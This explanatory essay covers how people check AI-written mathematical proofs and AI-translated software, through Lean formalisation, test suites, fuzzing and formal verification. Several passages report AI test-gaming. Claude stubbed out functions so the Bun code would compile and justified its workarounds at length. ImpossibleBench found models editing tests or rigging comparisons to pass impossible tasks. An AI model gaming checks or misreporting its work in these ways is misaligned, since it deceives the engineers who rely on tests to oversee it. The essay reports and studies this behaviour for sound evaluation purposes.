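4. Multiplying these together leaves at most about 1/k³ for each wave.

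The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, and the sum of 1/k³ over such a grid is finite because the power is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses one more derivative of F, which is always available because F has derivatives of every order, and gets 1/k⁴, whose sum is also finite. The paper's reasoning looks fine at this step, and the Lean proof didn't need the extra derivative.

The other, larger difference is in a later part of the argument, which shows that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean version uses a different method and adds a second measure, of how sharply the gap between the solutions varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

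Because of these differences, people can't cite the Lean proof as evidence that every step in the paper is right. The differences aren't evidence that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether it is. They don't weaken the theorem either, because the Lean proof uses its own limits throughout. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that the result is correct, though they call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible".

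AI systems can help find such differences. GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to describe each of these two. But Bastounis and colleagues had told it which result they were worried about, so its success doesn't show that it would find every difference in a long paper. They also still had to check its answers by hand.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translating mathematics into Lean. They summarise it by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", and they compare such translation with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every program.

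Their argument starts with a definition that may not define anything. Suppose a textbook gives an equation with a number n and some unknowns. The author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r is meaningless if N doesn't exist. If the equation is x + y = n, for example, N doesn't exist, because x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n.

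A faithful translator should refuse to translate this remark. An AI system could easily produce Lean code for it anyway, because Mathlib's standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean would then take N as 0 and r as 1, and accept the proof. A similar convention gave the zeta function a value at 1.

The mistake is easy to see in x + y = n. But Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with nine unknowns, whether N exists, not even a program that could consult an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. They then construct more complicated definitions for which the question is even harder, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

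The theorem rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every possible text, which is much more than anyone needs. An author who defines the smallest number with some property normally has to prove that such a number exists, and a translator can request that proof if it is missing. Human referees can't solve the general problem either. Programmers can prove that particular programs halt, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. The theorem also doesn't explain the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof, where the quantities are well defined and the AI system was free to choose another argument.

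Evidence from practice is mixed. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had succeeded only with results that were already in Mathlib. These comments cover individual books, not all 26, but they suggest that the AI checkers missed obvious problems.

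A more encouraging case is Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean. They wanted to test Masullo's text, so they recorded its mistakes instead of working around them. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis it was meant to prove. So people can use Lean to check a written argument, but they have to set out to do that.

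### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Several numbers from this release have circulated as if they measured how many of the results are right, but each counts something else:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Manuscripts released, whether or not anyone had checked them |
| About 45% | Manuscripts that came with some Lean code |
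| Around 38 of 290 | Theorems with Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main result |
| 3 | Manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error |

All of these figures come from Xena. They don't fit together perfectly, since 45% of 722 is about 325, not 290.

None of the 38 is known to be a mistake, and OpenAI never claimed that their code proved the main results. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published the papers before finishing some of the formalisations. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, but it is not the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on the social network Mastodon, believes that the code for a paper on another well-known problem, the homotopy hypothesis, has the same shortcoming.

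That leaves about 250 theorems whose Lean code apparently states the main result. In mid-November nobody had asked all four of Buzzard's questions about many of them, though he saw no reason to expect failures. McBurnett, who didn't claim to understand any of the formal proofs, had checked that they were all internally consistent, but such a check can't show that a statement has the meaning given in the paper. According to Avigad and colleagues, many of the written proofs in the release differ from their Lean versions "in subtle or significant ways".

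The other 400 or so papers had no Lean code, so people could judge them only by reading. All three withdrawn papers were in this group. The true error rate could be much higher than 3 in 400, or less than 1%, because the withdrawals include only the mistakes that somebody found and OpenAI acted on. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that in an earlier DeepMind project, only 6.5% of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be "meaningfully correct". OpenAI's model was newer, though, and probably much better.

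### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) think that a mathematical problem may remain unsolved even if the statement is right and every kernel accepts the proof. They distinguish between a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp, discuss and use elsewhere. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding its main ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

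De Toffoli and Duede accept that OpenAI's Lean proof makes the Navier–Stokes result certain. They call it an answer rather than a solution, because they want a solution to also provide understanding. They also think that understanding without rigour is a serious problem. Their example is William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s, which contained a major insight but had incomplete proofs. Critics argued that this held the field back.

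After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede further argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is special because, in principle, a person can go through it without taking anybody's word for the result. That is hard to say of 17 million lines of code. Anyone can rerun the checks, but they are then trusting a computer and a kernel. The difference is real but perhaps smaller than it sounds, since mathematicians already rely on colleagues for results outside their own fields, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

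Tao raises a more practical concern in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). After somebody finds and checks a proof, people still have to explain it clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it, and eventually it should reach the textbooks in its best form. AI has sped up the finding and checking far more than the rest, so he expects a growing pile of correct proofs that nobody has digested. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof that nobody can explain "incomplete", even if Lean has accepted it.

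But a theorem can be useful before anyone can explain it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's theorem removes that condition, and people can use the test without knowing how the proof works. The benefit here is small, because since 2002 mathematicians have had another fast test that doesn't need the hypothesis. But many other theorems had the same condition, and they all now hold without it.

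In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) compares formal proofs with software. Nobody can explain how a chess-playing neural network beats a grandmaster by looking at the numbers inside it, but people still regard it as a working program. The comparison works for someone who only wants to use a theorem, but less well for number theorists who hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them ideas for other problems.

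Using a theorem is also easier than building on its proof. A group of mathematicians was already formalising results about packing balls when Math Inc. produced its AI-written proof. Avigad and colleagues report that the group tried to clean up the AI-written code, then decided it would be quicker to start again, still with plenty of help from AI. But according to McBurnett, within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, Axiom had extended his method to a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number systems. That result still depends on three published theorems that Axiom did not formalise, but it suggests that people can reuse the method before they fully understand it, at least with AI's help.

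Both sides accept that the theorems are true, and both want explanations. They disagree about whether a problem counts as solved before anyone finds an explanation, which matters for prizes, jobs and what mathematicians choose to work on.

### How much of the Riemann proof can people explain?

McBurnett records that Buzzard told a reporter four days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

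The outline of the proof was known by then, but its first step, an upper limit for certain sums over the primes, was still a mystery. Bartosz Naskręcki, who made *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, used Lean to check the later steps separately, assuming that the limit holds. Those steps use fairly standard methods, but people still can't explain why the limit holds.

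On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. One edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines, and a compact one has about 76,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all six accepted it. The statements are identical to Alpöge's, but the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody had formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent.

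A careful code reviewer, at the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, would need 190 hours to read the compact edition, or about five weeks of full-time work. Alpöge's original would take more than 20 years. The main obstacle is now expertise rather than length, because very few people know enough number theory to follow the argument.

Several people have also written explanations, mostly with AI. Rubinstein followed the 265-page guide with a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps it still assumes. These texts have the same weakness as the Navier–Stokes paper. Lean has checked the code they describe but not the descriptions, so a mistake in one could mislead readers about why the theorem is true without casting doubt on the theorem.

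Experts are now studying the proof and explaining it to each other. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

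## How is a program checked when it is too long for anyone to read?

Claude's translation of Bun was hard to verify mostly because there was far too much code to read in 11 days. Engineers have long handled this problem by running the program and seeing what it does. Their main tool is a *test suite*, a collection of inputs with expected results that a computer runs automatically. A test suite covers only the inputs in it, whereas Lean's kernel can confirm a claim about every whole number at once.

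### How Claude translated Bun

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Claude translated Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Claude's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

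Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, and tried it out on three of the 1,448 files. The rest of the work went roughly like this:

1. One copy of Claude translated a file.
2. Two other copies, which saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, looked for ways in which it was wrong.
3. Another copy made the corrections.
4. When all the files existed, Claude worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
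5. Claude then ran Bun's test suite and repaired the code until every test passed.

On one version of Linux, the test suite has 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 comparisons between actual and expected results. When the suite first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files had failures, and two days later only 23 did. On May 14 the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and accepted the new code. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

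He had also read the guide, monitored the AI agents' output and compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original, though he doesn't say what fraction. Much of his reading was to check the process, including whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

### What a million comparisons missed

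By July 8 the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version didn't have. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One bug was in an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. In the Zig version, Bun's assertion always ran the code inside it. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished product, and this one contained a step the program needed. So the program worked in the version developers use for debugging but failed in the one users get.

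Another fault appeared only at a large scale. Claude had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects need. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

A third involved text in an encoding that uses two bytes for each unit. When a file had an odd number of bytes, the old program ignored the last one, but the new program crashed. A single test with an odd-length file would have caught this.

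Users found a different kind of problem within two days of the merge. In Rust, programmers have to mark code as "unsafe" if the compiler can't rule out memory errors in it, and other programmers should be able to call unmarked functions without worrying about such errors. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), one unmarked function could return a reference to memory the program had already released. The error occurred only under particular patterns of use, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe.

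Engineers can look for such errors with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code slowly and checks every use of memory. *2026 W20* (2026), a log of that week's changes, records that Bun's developers added a Miri check. But Miri finds an error only if a test triggers it, and the Rust project warns that Miri can't prove that no safe use of the code could cause one. It also doesn't support networking, which is a large part of what Bun does.

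The "unsafe" label makes the reading more manageable. By Sumner's count, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are inside unsafe blocks. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, a reviewer could read those in about 68 hours, instead of 1,950 for everything. Reading only those lines wouldn't catch the misplaced filename limit, but it would cover much of the code where Rust's own checks give the least protection.

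### If the tests were so good, why did Bun have so many bugs?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected the day after Sumner's article appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that people had not reviewed. He thinks the main way to eliminate bugs is to spend engineering time on them, whatever the language. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't neutral either, but his question is a good one.

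Part of the answer is that, during the translation, the tests only had to show whether the new program did what the old one did, not whether the old one was free of bugs. Also, many of the old bugs were memory errors, which Rust's compiler can reject before any test runs. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 reproducible bugs in the last Zig version. One bug leaked about 3 megabytes every time a program used Bun to package a project. After 2,000 repetitions, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. Some of that improvement came from better tools for finding leaks, which the team added after the translation.

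But Kelley is right that passing the suite was not enough, as the 19 regressions show, and there were probably more. The first stable release in Rust, announced in *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on August 20. Bun's notes for the next release, version 1.4.1, list fixes for 202 issues, at least 14 of them described as regressions in 1.4.0. In one, a web request with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early. In another, Bun reported an error instead of deleting a folder and its contents.

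Adding those 14 to the 19 would be misleading, because version 1.4 included new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues as well as the translation, and the notes don't include a cause for each regression. Bug counts also depend on how many people are looking. The evidence suggests only that the translation worked well enough for people to use it widely, and that the tests missed some faults that affected real projects.

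### GitHub replaced its program piece by piece

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned company that hosts software projects, moved more slowly when it rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. This program manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models, and several products depend on it, including the code editor VS Code. AI agents translated it from TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and that the AI use cost roughly $120,000. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that the rewrite wasn't affordable before AI agents.

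Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once because he thought the temporary code needed to connect old and new parts would be a nuisance. GitHub accepted that nuisance and used an interface that lets a JavaScript program call compiled code, so new Rust parts could work inside the old program. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub made the change in 128 separate pieces, with automated tests and human review, while it kept releasing new versions.

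Faults are easier to find when engineers replace a program in pieces. If the product stops working after they change one piece, they know where to look first and can put the old piece back. After a complete replacement, the fault could be anywhere in the program.

The slower pace also made reading more realistic. At 400 lines an hour, 800,000 lines take 2,000 hours, or 14.5 weeks for three to four full-time reviewers. Reading Bun's million lines in 11 days would have taken about 28 people working eight hours every day. Even so, Jovanović writes that no human read all of GitHub's Rust code. He also criticises the popular description of the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, which he had used himself in a video title. Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software.

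### Why a translation is the easiest case

Suppose a shop has an AI system write a program that gives free delivery on orders "over £50". Somebody has to decide whether an order of exactly £50 qualifies. If the AI system also writes the tests, it may make the same wrong guess in the program and the tests, and every test will pass. If the shop is replacing an old program, an engineer can enter a £50 order in the old one and see whether delivery is free.

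When a program is translated, the old program serves as the specification for the new one because it shows what the output should be for any input. Engineers can run both programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference, a method called *comparison testing* or differential testing. They don't need to work out the right answers in advance, so they can use a million inputs as easily as ten, including real ones recorded from users.

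Bun also had the advantage of a test suite written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions unchanged. If Claude had needed to translate the tests too, a mistake in a test could have hidden a mistake in the program.

Developers can also check a program against another that does the same job. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and the Bun project now runs part of the Node.js test suite after every change. Bun 1.4 passes 403 of 415 tests for handling web traffic but only 22 of 110 for one debugging component. Node.js developers wrote these tests for their own program, so the tests are less likely to reflect the assumptions of Bun's developers.

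Comparison testing finds differences between two programs, but it can't show which one is right. Prisma, a database company, had found that Bun's pool of database connections stopped working after the computer running it was paused and restarted. The pool still counted dead connections as live, so new requests waited forever. Prisma's engineers later tested the Rust version of Bun on the same problems, and it handled them correctly. Anyone who treated the old version as the standard would have counted this improvement as a fault.

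A test can fail because the new program works better than the old one. One of Bun's tests gave it a settings file with 25,000 nested sections and passed only if Bun returned an error message, because the old program didn't have enough memory set aside to read the file. The Rust version used less memory and could read it, so the test failed.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what another team would need to repeat Sumner's project: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an "extremely robust" test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many organisations with old software have neither the engineer nor the tests. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* cites a Microsoft job advertisement's goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and warns that it is dangerously naive to expect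 a few engineers with AI to modernise a multi-million-line system within months. Sumner met the advertisement's pace, but the program's author was still there and its behaviour was unusually well tested.

### What do 10,000 passes prove?

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs that users give it. If an engineer picks n of those inputs independently at random, the chance that they all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n pass, the engineer wants to know how large p could still be.

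The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate p that would make n passes and no failures less than 5% likely. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so pn is about 3. After n passes and no failures, then, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Random inputs, all passing | Failure rate is below about |
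|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 3,000,000,000 | one in a billion |

With a failure rate of 0.03%, a service that handles a million requests a day still fails on 300 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does, since a payment sent twice is much worse than a misprinted colour.

The rule can't be used on Bun's 60,624 tests to claim a failure rate below about 1 in 20,000, for two reasons. The tests are not a random sample of what users do, because people wrote them to cover particular features and past bugs. Claude also kept changing the program until those tests passed, so it would pass them however well it handled other inputs. Engineers can avoid this second problem by keeping some tests away from the AI system until the end, just as crystallographers set aside some of their measurements.

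If input number 6,000 fails and somebody repairs the fault, the earlier passes apply only to the old version of the program, so the count should start again with fresh inputs.

The bound also depends on who chooses the inputs. A program might work perfectly unless a file begins with one particular sequence of four bytes. There are about 4.3 billion (256⁴) possible sequences, so 10,000 random files have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of including one that triggers the failure, but an attacker who has read the code can trigger it every time. The attack on KataGo worked for the same reason. Its good record came from games against opponents who weren't looking for that weakness. Showing that no input causes a failure takes a proof, which engineers can write for some programs.

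### Testing with inputs that nobody would choose

Random-input testing, or *fuzzing*, runs a program on huge numbers of strange inputs and watches for crashes. Random inputs would take billions of attempts to find a specific four-byte sequence that triggers a bug, but a *coverage-guided* fuzzer can be much faster. It records which parts of the program each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches a new part.

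Suppose the program checks the four bytes one at a time. An input with the right first byte reaches the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies the next byte. Each byte takes 256 attempts on average, so all four take about 1,000 instead of 4.3 billion. The advantage disappears if the program checks all four bytes in a single step, unless the fuzzer has some other way to look inside that step.

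After the translation, Bun's team set up fuzzing of this kind for all of its parsers, the parts that read text in a particular format. Sumner writes that by July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed repairs. Claude writes the repairs and people review them.

Those 100 billion runs don't establish a failure rate of 3 in 100 billion, because some of them failed and the inputs were deliberately odd, not a sample of what users type. A fuzzer also normally detects only crashes and similar breakdowns, so it would miss a parser that reads "10" as "100" and carries on. To catch that error, engineers need to know the right answer. The old program is useful here too, because the fuzzer can send every strange input to both versions.

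Sumner and Kelley disagree about whether Bun was fuzzed while it was still written in Zig. Sumner writes that his team was already fuzzing Bun's functions around the clock. Kelley recalls the team telling Zig's developers on calls that it was not fuzzing anything.

### Letting some users go first

A *staged release* gives a new version of a program first to people who have agreed to try it, then to larger groups, with the old version ready in case something goes wrong. This can expose faults too rare for a small test to catch. If a fault affects 1 user in 10,000, a group of 100 testers has only about a 1% chance of including anyone affected, but among 50,000 early users, about five would run into it.

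Sumner accepted the Rust code in May but didn't think it was ready for a normal release, so volunteers could install it as an early version. On June 17 Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code, its programming tool, and Sumner said "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) independently confirmed part of this account by searching a copy of Claude Code, where he found Bun's new version number and the names of 563 Rust files. The stable release came two months after June 17, about 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the code.

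However, even millions of computers running Claude Code could not reveal faults in the parts of Bun that Claude Code never uses. Staged release also depends on somebody noticing the fault. Users are likely to notice a crash, but they could miss a wrong number in a report for years.

GitHub also let users choose whether to run the Rust program inside the program that called it. In early October, this option was still off by default. By the company's measurements, the Rust program was 6 to 21 times faster when run this way and 3 to 6 times faster when run separately.

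### Code that passes the tests but that nobody wants

Code has to work today, but other people also have to understand it and change it later. Sumner therefore asked for Rust code that closely resembled the original Zig, so that his team could still navigate it.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, and an AI system's solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions. The maintainers judged that about half of the solutions that passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

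Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and the figure of about half allows for this. The rejected code sometimes had poor style, but some of it broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

The comparison puts the AI systems at one disadvantage, because a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. The systems also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A smaller METR study from 2025, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, had found an even larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use without changes.

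Results from everyday work are less stark. Microsoft reports on ten months in which its Copilot agent proposed 878 changes to .NET, a widely used set of programming tools. Its engineers accepted 535, or 67.9% of those that had been decided, compared with 87.1% of changes by Microsoft's own staff. These numbers aren't comparable with METR's, because engineers chose which tasks to give the agent and could ask it for corrections. They also had time to review the changes, which added about 95,000 lines in ten months, whereas Claude at its peak wrote that much of Bun in about 73 minutes.

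### Passing the tests without doing the task

An AI system can sometimes make tests pass without solving the problem. Suppose a function should decide whether a year is a leap year, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that returns yes for 2024 and no for every other year passes all three.

Claude took a similar shortcut during the translation of Bun. When Sumner asked it to get all the code to compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Claude also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. The test suite would probably have exposed most of the empty functions later, because a function that does nothing rarely gives the expected result.

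Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often AI systems cheat on tests. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for the sum of two numbers while the test expects the sum plus one. An honest system should follow the instructions and fail the test, or point out the contradiction. Every pass therefore counts as cheating, and nobody has to judge the system's intentions.

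OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version of the benchmark based on SWE-bench. Models cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, or changing how the program compared two values so that the comparison always succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more often.

The experiment shows that passing a test can be worthless as evidence when the system that wrote the code could see or change the tests. The 76% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 cheated in normal work, where an honest solution usually exists and may be easier than a trick. It is also a result for a model from 2025.

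Hiding the tests from the AI systems reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the systems also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Engineers can avoid some of this loss by showing the system one set of tests and keeping another for the end. The second set is easy to make when the program is a translation of an older one, since the old program can produce as many new answers as needed, but for a new program somebody has to work out those answers first.

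## What does formal proof add when the output is software?

A proof can cover every input to a program, including the rare ones that tests miss, but only if somebody can state exactly what the program should do.

An engineer might test a function that sorts numbers into ascending order by running it on 3, 1, 2 and on some longer lists. But ten numbers of 64 bits each, a standard size on modern computers, can form more than 10¹⁹² different lists, so tests can cover only a tiny share of them.

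One simple way to sort a list has two rules:

1. If the list is empty, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, set the first number aside, sort the rest in the same way, and then insert the number you set aside just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there isn't one.

The proof follows the same two rules. The function sorts the empty list correctly. If it sorts every list of nine numbers correctly, it also sorts every list of ten correctly, because putting one more number in its proper place keeps the list in order and loses no numbers. The same argument applies from length 0 to length 1, from 1 to 2, and so on, so the function sorts lists of every length correctly. A proof assistant can check this the same way it checks a mathematical proof.

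### A sort that returns an empty list

Suppose an engineer proves only that a sorting function's output is in order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would also meet that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The specification therefore also has to require that each number appear equally often in the input and the output. If it required only that every number in either list appear somewhere in the other, a function could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and still satisfy it. Even a function that meets the full specification could be too slow to use, because the specification sets no limit on running time.

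*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A function is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 passes verification, even though 0 is the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

They also had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 Dafny programs for simple programming tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of them. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a statement about the result that referred to the separate specification. The prompt came from earlier research, and its example didn't state the expected result either, so these numbers don't measure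 Claude's ability. But they show that a high acceptance rate can mean little. Another system, which Vempaty and colleagues built themselves, accepted only programs that referred to their specifications, and 11–15% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project as a way to turn tests into proofs.

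The libraries already had fuzz tests, because they belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test uses a *harness*, a short program that takes some input and passes it to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project reused these harnesses as specifications:

1. A compiler combines the library and a harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. For code in C and C++, it adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
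2. Software generates the statement to prove, which is essentially that this program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched version.

Claude can easily cheat at the fourth step by removing features, since a library that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for people to audit.

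Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses. Each proof shows that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally without misusing memory or failing an assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The project could choose a higher limit and repeat the proof. Some harnesses also check results, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing it with the original, and their proofs cover these checks too.

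Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Where Claude patched a library, the proof applies to the patched version, not to older copies that people still use.

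### A correct proof about a faulty library

The proofs cover only what the harnesses do, so they don't show that the 123 libraries are free of bugs, or even that they never crash.

Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its read function should never return more data than remains, but it mistakenly compares each request with the total size. Suppose a program requests 40 of 64 bytes, then another 40. Only 24 remain, but the function allows the second request because 40 is less than 64, and it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once each time it opens the data, so it never triggers the mistake. Claude could correctly prove that the harness never crashes on any input, but ordinary programs that use the library could still crash.

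This library is invented, but the problem affects real ones. Across 29 of the project's libraries, the harness included an average of 22.1% of the functions available to other programs. New AI-written harnesses, which can call a library's functions in any permitted order, raised the average to 89.3%. Fuzzing the libraries with these harnesses exposed new bugs, though the number isn't reported. Nobody has yet proved that the new harnesses never crash. That is much harder, because the proof has to cover call sequences of any length, and the library's memory can change with every call.

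The proofs also assume a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread, so the proofs don't cover bugs that arise when two parts of a program run at the same time. They don't cover hardware faults either. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V, so they run different compiled code. A week after the announcement, the security company Zellic published what it believes is the first proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

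Outsiders can recheck only some of the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries.

### Two years to build, twenty to prove

Before AI could write proofs, few software projects had enough people and time to write them. The best-known one that did is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use the computer's memory and hardware. Lim and colleagues estimate that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

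The work by Anthropic and Theorem took a few weeks, EconoTimes reports, and produced about 180 million lines of proof, by OpenNET's count. But the two projects proved very different things. In 2009 the seL4 team proved that its C code does what a detailed specification requires. The team later extended the proof to the compiled program and showed that the specification implies strong security properties. Showing that a test program never crashes is a much weaker result, so comparing the projects overstates how much less work proofs now take. Claude's closest equivalent to the seL4 proof is a proof, also described by OpenNET, that the Linux version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

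The cost of formal proof has fallen enough to change which programs are worth verifying. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this and would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

### How verified programs have failed

Compilers are a good test of formal verification, because a faulty one can introduce bugs into correct programs. CompCert, a C compiler, was one of the first large programs to come with a proof, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert that optimise code, but found some in its unverified front end, the part that first reads the program.

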